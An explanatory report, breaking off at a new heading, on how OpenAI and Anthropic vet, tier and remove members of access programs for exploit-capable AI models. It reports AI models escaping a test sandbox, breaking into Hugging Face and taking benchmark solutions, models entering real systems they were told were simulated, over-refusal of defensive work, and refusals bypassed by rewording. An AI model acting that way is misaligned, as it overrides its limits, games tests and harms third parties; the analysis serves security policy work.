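# How vetted-access programs for offensive cyber capabilities should choose, monitor and expel members

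## What vetted access is and how it can fail

Vetted access means that the holder of a powerful capability gives it only to people and organizations it has approved, under conditions and with some supervision. In computer security, the capability is now a class of AI models that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, run the largest programs. The company that runs a program is its operator, and the people and organizations it lets in are its members.

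The ability to find serious software flaws is a reason both to restrict these models and to share them, because someone who finds a flaw can get it fixed or exploit it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the company's first restricted release, reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years.

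### Why a request does not reveal who is asking

A request to an AI model is dual-use if it serves both defenders and attackers. For example, a vendor might announce that a bug in its file-transfer server lets outsiders run commands on the machine, and issue a patch. Someone then asks a model for a working exploit, which is code that uses the bug to take control of the machine. The sender might be an incident responder, whose job is to find out how intruders got into a company and to get them out. She would run the exploit against a copy of the server, compare the traces it leaves with those in the company's logs, and check that the patch closes the hole. But a criminal with a list of unpatched servers could send a request with the same wording and use the same code to break into them.

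*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) argues that a filter cannot take the sender's role into account if the submitted text is its only information. Responders and attackers send different mixes of requests over time, and the paper does not suggest otherwise, but a single exploit does not reveal the job of the person who requested it.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this limit in July 2026 while responding to a break-in on its servers by an autonomous AI system. Its staff wanted a model to help them read a log of more than 17,000 events, which meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code. The commercial AI services blocked the requests because their safeguards, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one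 whose files anyone can download and run), on its own machines.

That is one company's experience. Siddik also cites a benchmark of 2,390 tasks from a collegiate cyber-defense competition, in which models refused defensive requests 2.72 times as often as neutral ones. They refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system and 34.3% of requests to analyze malware. The benchmark does not show why the models refused, and its rates may not hold elsewhere.

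Asking people what they want the code for provides little protection, because anyone can write a more convincing opening to their request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests for identical actions: search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download them, and erase the audit logs. Three leading models refused one version and complied with the other purely because the opening lines differed.

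Linder and colleagues would rather grade the technical substance of a request, including how much of an attack it completes and how much it helps a defender. A scan of private code for common flaws contributes little to an attack. If the request also asks for exploits, the model does the main technical work, and if it also asks the model to find live targets and attack them, the model does nearly everything. This grading works well for simple scans and full attacks. It works less well for requests to exploit a known flaw, which fall in between and are valuable to both attackers and defenders. It also misses an attacker who splits the job into small pieces that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues themselves suggest giving more permissive access to users who have verified their identity.

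Operators have taken the same approach. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Vetting the user provides information that the request lacks, but only if the evidence about the user is good. Siddik requires that an independent party issue the proof of a person's role, that the proof expire, that the issuer be able to revoke it, and that others be able to audit it. Even if the proof meets these conditions, someone who steals it can use it.

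### The working vocabulary

People use "bug" for several things that differ greatly in value to an attacker. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes them. An input that crashes a program may have no other use. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that someone could exploit a flaw, and defenders need it to show a busy maintainer that their report should take priority over others. A working exploit delivers control or access. Hardened targets such as phones usually require an exploit chain, which uses several flaws one after another. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for working, exclusive attacks on the iPhone, which gives a sense of how much more they are worth than a simple crash.

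An operator could therefore allow proofs of concept widely and restrict exploits, but a proof of concept can be developed into an exploit. In the ExploitGym benchmark, an AI agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must produce a working exploit. Siddik reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 157 of 898 cases.

Public models carry two kinds of safeguard. The model itself is trained to refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers screen its inputs and outputs and can block them. An operator can turn off the classifiers for a single member, but reducing refusals requires a differently trained model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as building exploit chains or bypassing logins. The company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them with all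 safeguards on and 2.0% with the system-level safeguards off, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. For the most dangerous work, then, deciding who gets the retrained model matters much more than deciding who can use the general model without classifiers.

Programs usually divide access into tiers, each with its own capabilities, entry conditions and controls. Members of every tier must also stay within a scope, which is the set of systems and actions that a target's owner has authorized. Running the same command outside that scope can be a crime. OpenAI limits its program to systems that members own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

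Members are supposed to handle the flaws they find through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with flaws that nobody had patched yet. It published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. Once Anthropic reveals the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the finding in April. Until then, the hash is no help to an attacker.

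### From a pilot to tiers

OpenAI announced its plan in December 2025. In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company conceded that no system could guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severely hurting defensive work. The programs then grew quickly:

- 5 February 2026: OpenAI began a pilot, which it described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The company's own example of an ambiguous request was "find vulnerabilities in my code". Researchers and teams who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only program.
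- 7 April: Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.
- 14 April: OpenAI said it was expanding its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered its highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer refusals.
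- June: Anthropic had widened access to its restricted model to more than 200 companies and governments, after two months in which organizations lobbied for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.
- 10 August: OpenAI reorganized its program, by then called Daybreak, into a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for exploit work.
- 21 August: Anthropic began putting its Mythos 5 model inside constrained products, tools that run the model in the background and hand the user only a finished result such as a patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives the reason: the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can steer the model directly.
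- 6 October: Anthropic opened three tiers under its Cyber Verification Program and moved the Glasswing members into the top one.
- 5 November: OpenAI introduced its latest Daybreak model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set.

OpenAI began with identity checks that an individual could pass, while Anthropic began with a short list of large organizations it had picked itself. By autumn, both companies were taking applications from individuals and organizations and sorting applicants into tiers.

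### Five ways a program fails

Screening relies heavily on documents, so an operator can admit an attacker who uses someone else's genuine ones. In *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, Kapko (2026) reported on a 62-year-old who let his co-conspirators apply for almost 100 jobs under his identity and top secret security clearance. The scheme had limited success, but because the clearance was real, an employer who checked only its validity would not have detected the fraud.

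A member who was honest when admitted can later become an insider threat. For example, a tester with a clean record might lose his job, fall into debt or quarrel with his employer, and then misuse his access. Stricter admission does little to prevent this, because there may have been nothing to find when he applied. The operator's own staff and contractors can become insider threats in the same way, and OpenAI lists an insider-risk program among its defenses.

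Access can also leak from members and contractors to people whom nobody vetted. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined his access with leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where the model was. They reportedly used it continuously for two weeks, though not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the approved companies probably had access. His number is a guess, but an operator that approves fifty organizations in effect approves everyone to whom they give a login.

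A member's AI agent can go beyond its scope without anyone intending harm. The system that broke into Hugging Face turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI (2026) explained that its staff had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, with refusals reduced and classifiers off. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software that fetched code packages and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions and took them from its production database. Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. Siddik reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had entered real organizations' systems after being told they were in an offline simulation.

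Both companies were testing their own models, so neither case involved a member of a program. But members receive models with some of the same safeguards removed, and may well contain those models less carefully than the companies that built them. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse.

In the fifth failure, the operator refuses or removes a legitimate defender. This failure is the hardest to notice because it involves no break-in, and the harm appears later, as a flaw that stayed open or an intrusion that took longer to understand. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its program, but only after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers.

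### Why keeping attackers out shuts defenders out

Stricter vetting can stop more attackers but also turn away more honest applicants. In a hypothetical program, 10,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. A moderate check rejects 80 of the attackers and, by mistake, 5% of the honest applicants, which is 495 people. A stricter check that demands more proof rejects 95 attackers, but also 20% of the honest applicants, or 1,980 people. The stricter check stops 15 more attackers and denies access to 1,485 more defenders, or 99 for each additional attacker stopped. That may be worthwhile if one attacker could shut down a hospital system, but it is not worthwhile if the attacker can get much the same help from an open-weight model.

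Vetting mistakes also affect some applicants more than others. Employer letters, company registrations and client references show that an applicant has institutional backing, which is only loosely related to honesty. A solo researcher may have none of these, while someone using a cleared contractor's identity has strong documentation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* admits individuals only to the lowest of its three tiers, whatever their record.

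Some precautions reduce misuse without shutting out defenders. A hardware security key makes an account harder to steal and is very little trouble for an honest member. Better evidence, such as a public record of flaws the applicant has found and reported, can help the operator both reject more attackers and admit more defenders. But if the operator only asks for more of the same evidence, fewer attackers and fewer defenders get in. Some of the excluded defenders then run an open-weight model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did, and no operator can see how they use it.

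## OpenAI's Daybreak program

Daybreak's Blue tier is for defensive work, such as reviewing code for flaws, analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. The Red tier is for offensive work that the target's owner has authorized, such as writing exploits or running a penetration test, a staged attack meant to find weak points before a real attacker does. In August 2026 OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organizations. By the end of November only organizations could apply for Red, though OpenAI said some individuals might have access as an exception.

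### What each tier unlocks

Members get fewer refusals on some models and not on others. OpenAI gave this breakdown at the end of November 2026:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
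| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

So Blue doesn't help members who want to use OpenAI's newest general models for security work. The cutoff is GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale of dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, Astra received that rating because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Blue members can use Astra, but with the same safeguards as the public, which OpenAI says it is working to change.

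The one exception is that Blue users in organizations with Red approval get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models. Two people with the same job and tier can therefore have quite different tools, depending on their employer.

### What the refusal test measures

The best public evidence on the gap between the tiers is still OpenAI's August test of advanced requests. Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0% of the requests. The earlier Red model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3%, and OpenAI says security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

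One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a Mac program that bypasses the prompts protecting Keychain, Apple's password store, and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Stolen cookies can let a thief into someone's accounts without a password. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol both with and without Blue.

Blue turns off the classifiers that screen security requests. OpenAI says these classifiers sometimes block legitimate defensive work. The 2.0% does not measure how much Blue helps with such work, for example reading logs after a break-in, because the test covers only advanced requests that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always refuses on its own.

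As OpenAI describes it, the test also measures how often a model will respond, which does not establish that the resulting code works. The two models are much closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym but worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to shorter reports. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access performed best on ExploitBench, where an agent must turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, under the standard limit of 300 turns.

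That last result is hard to reconcile with the 2.0%, because the model refused nearly every advanced request in one test but wrote exploits for a major browser in another. OpenAI does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the model's refusals depend on how someone frames the task, as Linder and colleagues found with other models. If so, a patient attacker with Blue access could get much more from the model than the 2.0% suggests, and an operator should not treat the lower tier as harmless.

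### How an individual gets in

Individuals apply for Blue through a checklist in ChatGPT. Applicants must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. They must then turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that disables passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email. They must instead register at least two secure ways to sign in, including a physical security key.

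The secret stored on the key must be impossible to copy to another device, and OpenAI must be able to verify the key's model when the applicant registers it. OpenAI does not accept passkeys saved on a phone or in a password manager, and it names two models of physical key that it also rejects. An applicant who loses every sign-in method and every recovery key may permanently lose the account. OpenAI first gave existing members until 1 September 2026 to comply, then extended the deadline to 1 October.

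The identity check begins only after this. Persona, an identity-verification company, examines a government ID, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of the applicant's device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the ID check ties a real person to the account, while the key protects that account at every later login.

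Applicants pay for a plan and a key before they know whether they will get in, and OpenAI warns that finishing every step does not guarantee approval. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. OpenAI's help pages do not list them, so some applicants may find out they are excluded only by trying to join.

These checks are good at establishing who someone is and keeping thieves out of the account. They are much less useful for predicting what the person will do with the model. OpenAI says it considers the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security more broadly, and it may ask for more information. But none of its published steps for individuals involves providing past work, references or a record of reported flaws. The checks would also be weak against an accomplice like the cleared contractor in Kapko's report, who could pass the ID check himself and then hand over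 the key.

Members can lose access if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a qualifying key. To regain access, they must fix the problem, verify their identity again and go through another review.

### How an organization gets in

Any employee can start an organization's application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. The form asks about the organization, its main contact, its relationship with OpenAI and its planned work. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and presents them as an addition to the company's other safeguards.

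Whoever submits the form must attest that the information is accurate, that they have authority to sign, that they will promptly correct any errors, and that the organization accepts the terms. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona next asks the contact by email to complete a "Know Your Business" check, which verifies a company the way an ID check verifies a person. OpenAI then runs its own checks on eligibility and suitability, and decides on Blue and Red separately.

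An approved organization must still turn on access, because every Daybreak control is off by default. For staff who use ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a workspace owner turns on access for approved users and groups. For software that the organization connects to the models, an owner turns on access for a particular project, a compartment of the account with its own keys. The account's default project is not eligible. For Red, the organization must also require staff to log in through single sign-on, a central login that the employer controls.

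Users then have to select Daybreak when they make a request. In the Codex app, for example, standard safeguards apply until the user switches Daybreak on. OpenAI suggests that a new member test the setup by asking for a proof of concept for a publicly known flaw in React, a toolkit for building websites, and running it only on a local machine.

These requirements limit how many people can reach the permissive models, but customer organizations do most of the selection. OpenAI says it may verify an enterprise customer as an organization instead of verifying each user. An employee may therefore get Red access without showing OpenAI an ID, while a solo researcher has to show one for Blue. Whether this is sensible depends on how well employers check their own staff, and OpenAI's published steps do not require any particular checks.

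### Extra conditions for GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November to a small group of Red customers. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported that all Red customers would get the model over the following weeks. At the end of November, the model still required separate approval, and OpenAI verified each organization's security setup before granting access.

By default, software can call GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the organization has registered, so a stolen access key won't work from anywhere else. This restriction does not stop misuse by an employee inside the approved network or by an intruder who has taken over a machine there.

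A second condition is that projects with zero data retention, for which OpenAI keeps no copy of prompts and outputs, generally have to run Private Safety Processing. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal instead of the customer's content. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also added identity and account-security requirements. The model also checks in with OpenAI more often when a user asks for something high-risk.

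OpenAI built a test of how well the model stays within scope. It gives an agent a hard task and surrounds the agent with services that are easy to hack but off limits. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something off limits in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With OpenAI's safety instructions added, the rate for GPT-6 Cyber fell to zero. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI wrote the test itself and modeled it on one known incident, the Hugging Face break-in.

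It is less clear that OpenAI chose the right model for its network-address rule, which it states only for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI rates both GPT-6 Cyber and Astra as Critical, and says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks. Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. Every Red organization can use Astra with fewer refusals. If Irregular is right, a stolen Red key that works on Astra is nearly as dangerous as a stolen key for GPT-6 Cyber, which the rule is meant to protect against.

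### The terms an organization accepts

The application form includes a contract of six clauses, plus a few more for government work. The version discussed here is from 9 August 2026, the day before OpenAI introduced Blue and Red. It comes from *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*, the Albanian edition of the form, which gives the clauses in English. The clauses use the program's older name, Trusted Access for Cyber, and OpenAI may have revised them since.

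**Duty to report changes.** Under the first clause, the organization guarantees that its application is correct "in all respects" and must tell OpenAI about material changes. But the clause also makes failure to report any outdated information a material breach. Read literally, this puts a company that forgets to mention a new contact person in breach, along with one that conceals a new owner. The person signing promises only that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge after reasonable checks. The duty helps keep honest members' records current, but a member that has turned dishonest is unlikely to report that it has.

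**Approved uses.** The second clause limits access to legitimate, defensive and authorized security work by the organization's own personnel. The third defines "cyber abuse" to include exploitation, evading detection and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to others), all of which penetration testers do routinely. An exception permits authorized testing and research as long as the work does not enable real-world harm, target live systems without authorization or give practical help to abusers. A tester can show a client's written permission, but it is much harder to show that the work will not enable harm, since a proof of concept published after a fix can still help criminals attack machines that nobody has updated.

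The fourth clause limits access to staff who need it and bars the organization from sharing or selling that access to outsiders without OpenAI's written consent. The organization is responsible for everything done with its credentials and must report suspected misuse immediately.

A security consultancy that tests clients' networks appears to satisfy one of OpenAI's rules and break another. Members may test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission, but the onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from the internal work that Daybreak is for. The alternative is a separate partner program, through which companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike can build the models into products and services, as Axios reported. For managed services, OpenAI specifies that the partner's trained staff operate the models and the customer receives the results.

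The fifth clause lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary to protect its services or its business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, ask for more documents, or impose new conditions. The clause does not oblige OpenAI to give notice or reasons, or to hear an appeal. Whether an operator can justify that much discretion is a general question about expulsion.

The sixth clause is an uncapped indemnity. If someone uses the organization's credentials in a way that breaks the terms, and a third party brings a claim as a result, the organization must cover OpenAI's costs, including legal fees. The usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply. The clause covers "any use" of the credentials in violation of the terms, with no exception for theft. If a criminal stole a member's key and used it to break into a hospital, and the hospital sued OpenAI and won, the member could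 owe the full amount.

The indemnity gives a company with something to lose a strong reason to guard its key carefully. A bank can insure itself or absorb the cost, but a five-person consultancy might reasonably decide not to apply. An attacker using a shell company can ignore the clause because there is nothing to collect. The indemnity therefore does more to make honest members careful than to keep dishonest ones out. It exempts government bodies that cannot legally agree to it.

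The extra terms for government members limit use to an approved government mission or to infrastructure that a government has validated as protected. They prohibit offensive operations. Contractors may use the access only to support that approved work, not for their own corporate security.

### A fault that removed approved members

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI removed some individual Blue members because of a technical fault in its verification process. It had posted a notice about this by 20 August. The company called the fault its error, apologized and emailed the affected members asking them to reapply. It said it would judge them under its current requirements and did not promise to readmit them. The notice does not describe the fault or give the number of people affected.

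One affected member described their case on OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*. They had been approved for more than a month when they lost access. They reapplied as instructed and were told that their identity could not be verified or their account was ineligible. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier result or change the new one, which they called a "definitive eligibility result". In another thread, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a member describes losing access a day after the welcome email, with no explanation, and a second person reports the same problem. That thread does not establish that the same fault was responsible.

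These accounts are one-sided and don't establish whether the removals were justified. The notice is consistent with two explanations. The fault may have led OpenAI to approve people who had not properly passed, in which case OpenAI was right to remove them and the later rejections may be correct. Or it may have corrupted the records of people who had passed, in which case OpenAI shut out legitimate defenders and then made them retake the test.

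The members could not find out which it was. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind a result. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an attacker who learns which check he failed knows what to fake next time. But the same rule applies when OpenAI has admitted that its own process went wrong. OpenAI invites affected members who still lack access to reply to its email with details, though the member on the forum had already contacted support twice and was still locked out.

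## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's invitation-only program, had about 50 member organizations in April 2026. Anthropic let others apply for access to Mythos models six months later. It expected the first members to look for flaws in their own systems, test compiled programs without the source code, and run penetration tests, and it set aside up to $100 million in credits for this work.

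On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations, based in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose them because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

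This criterion selects organizations with a lot to lose from an attack, but they are not necessarily the best at keeping the model safe. Anthropic therefore made each newcomer meet its security requirements first. Requirements for partners would not have stopped the unauthorized access to Mythos Preview in April, however, which reportedly came through one of Anthropic's own contractors. The bigger problem with invitations was scale. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and no company can pick that many by hand.

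Anthropic was also running a separate program that took applications, the first Cyber Verification Program. It covered the less capable Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides the requests that the company's classifiers block into two groups, prohibited uses and high-risk dual uses. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, have almost no defensive purpose, and Anthropic blocked them even for members. It lifted the block for members on high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a flaw or building attack tools.

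That single level was broad. Anthropic's approval email from September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), lifted the default blocks on basic penetration testing, bug bounty work (finding flaws for companies that pay outsiders to report them) and red teaming (playing the attacker in a realistic exercise), but only for the uses the member had described in the application.

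On 6 October Anthropic merged the two programs. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a new version with three tiers, from which security teams choose the one that suits their work.

### The three tiers

Every tier includes the same models, from Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 onward, and the tiers differ in how much the safeguards block. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps its specialized security models for Red members. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic had these rules:

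| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Adds authorized penetration testing, red teaming and exploit development | Adds authorized testing of critical infrastructure and research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
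| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Required security | Multi-factor login | Phishing-resistant login, company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks | Everything for Red Team, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

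Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports how the tiers performed on CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks. The public model's safeguards blocked the first prompt every time. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

So a member who moves up to Red Team loses essentially all the automatic blocking for this kind of attack, and the vetting for that tier has to make up for it. Even Defense Access failed to block four of the 50 attempts, and an attacker can keep trying while he has an account. The test also doesn't measure how often Defense Access interferes with legitimate work, which Anthropic admits still happens in every tier.

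### Seats and keys

The seat limits address a weakness of Glasswing, where a member organization could have given the model to large numbers of staff. In the upper two tiers, members may add only people from the team they named in the application. Every account administrator takes up a seat, whether or not they use the model. If a member using Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers, exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. An administrator who carelessly adds too many people could therefore cut off a whole red team during a test.

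These limits still let many people in. If roughly 200 Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access and each filled 25 seats, 5,000 people would have the least restricted version of the models. Defense Access has no default limit. On a Team plan, one of Anthropic's business subscriptions, it applies to every user, so a small company that joins for its one security engineer gives its salespeople the same access.

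Defense members may currently use API keys that expire within seven days. An API key is a long password that lets a program call the model, and anyone who copies one can use it until it expires. From 15 December 2026, Defense members may not use API keys at all and must use phishing-resistant logins, such as a physical security key that won't work on a fake login page.

Anthropic recommends replacing keys with short-lived tokens, as described in its *Workload Identity Federation*. The member's software first gets a signed token from the member's existing login service, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. Anthropic checks this token against rules set by the member, then issues its own token, which expires within minutes. A thief who copies a seven-day key might have a week to use it, while a copied token soon becomes useless. The change does much less to stop an intruder who controls a member's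 machine and can keep requesting new tokens, and it does nothing to stop a dishonest employee.

Anthropic gives inconsistent instructions for the upper tiers. Applicants must attest that they replace their keys at least every seven days, but the setup steps for Claude Console require them to turn keys off, and a workspace stays inactive until it complies. A firm could pass the application and then find that it has to rebuild its automated tools. Anthropic's software can at least check the key settings directly, whereas the application asks for an attestation about background checks and controlled devices.

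### What a red team must show

Applicants for Red Team Access find the description that fits them and supply the matching evidence. The evidence can establish that the organization exists and has a real security operation, that its people are competent, or that the owners of the systems it tests have authorized the work. Sorted this way, the requirements are uneven:

| Applicant | Existence | Competence | Authorization |
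|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Proof of a security program, plus the testing team's name, lead and approximate size | Certified testers, public work or a redacted test report | Confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance |
| Established testing firm | One recognized credential | The same credential | Nothing further |
| Small testing firm | Business registration at least a year old, plus public information about its testing services | At least two certified testers | A client's reference, or a redacted test report or statement of work, dated within the past year |
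| Government team | The testing team's name, lead and approximate size | Certified testers, public work or a redacted test report | Confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance |

Every organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number for a business check. To prove that its employer has a security program, an in-house team can submit the cybersecurity section of the employer's latest annual report, a current outside audit such as ISO 27001, or evidence of a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. Operators of critical infrastructure can instead cite a security obligation in their sector, and they must also show that they are listed in their sector's registry.

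An established firm needs only one credential in its own name. It can hold a testing accreditation, such as one from the industry body CREST, or be a full member of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. It can also be one of the organizations that assign numbers in CVE, the public catalog of known software flaws, or have a recent credit for finding a flaw listed there.

These credentials vary a lot in strength. A firm gets an accreditation by satisfying an outside body that examines how it works, but it can get a CVE credit if someone there finds one flaw, even a minor one in an obscure program. AI models have made such flaws much easier to find. A new firm that can't meet the four requirements for small firms could therefore get a single CVE credit and apply as an established one. Anthropic warns that matching a description doesn't guarantee approval, so a reviewer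 might catch this. A solo researcher with the same credit cannot apply for this tier.

The evidence of authorization is the weakest part of the application. In-house and government teams only have to confirm that they get approval for each test. A small firm's statement of work can show that one client agreed to one test in the past year. No applicant can prove that the owner of its next target will consent, because it may not have arranged that test yet. The operator can check for that consent only once the member is using the model.

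Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently of the applicant, such as an entry in a public registry or certification directory. It warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. This is close to Siddik's conditions for proof of a person's role. An accreditation body is independent of the firm, can withdraw the accreditation, and typically publishes a list of its members. A client reference has none of these advantages, and the client may be a friend.

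None of this evidence measures honesty directly. A criminal group could register a company, wait a year, hire two certified testers and arrange a reference. The delay and expense would probably deter opportunists but not a well-funded state agency.

### Specialized Access and the US government

Specialized Access has no such menu. Applicants must show that they have authority to test systems like power grids or flight operating systems, and they must list the activities that they can't carry out with Red Team Access. The list is a good test of need, since an organization that merely wants the best tools will struggle to name anything. Running critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic steers most infrastructure operators to Defense Access.

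Anthropic is exempting Glasswing members from this test and moving them into the least restricted tier without requiring new approval for current models. It originally chose them because so many people depend on their code, and a company that maintains a web browser may never need to test a power grid. They had already been using Mythos models for months, so a lower tier might have disrupted their work. But as a result, many members of the least restricted tier never had to show that they need it.

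Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the US government vet members of this tier together. The government can also interrupt access for everyone, and once ordered all access to Mythos 5 suspended under export controls. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored access for a set of US organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

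### Using the models for customers

By default, members may use the program only for internal work, meaning security work on their own code, products and infrastructure. Bug bounty research counts as internal if the member does it independently and not for a client. Work for customers needs a second approval, and each service or product needs its own application.

The process is odd for a penetration testing firm, which qualifies for Red Team Access because it tests other people's systems but can't use that access for clients until Anthropic has approved the service. That approval takes about another week. Still, the firm knows it needs approval for client work, whereas a consultancy can't easily tell whether OpenAI's terms allow its ordinary client work.

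Anthropic treats customer work differently depending on how close the customer gets to the model:

- **Managed service:** The member's own staff use the model and review the results. The customer receives only finished work, such as a report or patched code, and never prompts the model or sees its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for these.
- **Constrained product:** The customer uses a tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. In October Anthropic was only collecting expressions of interest. By the start of December it was accepting applications for defensive products, as long as Anthropic could retain the data.
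- **Unconstrained product:** This covers every other product for customers, including any that lets them write their own prompts. Applications are not open.

For services and constrained products, the member must name a security contact and a company officer who signs off. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the program.

### What a patch gives away

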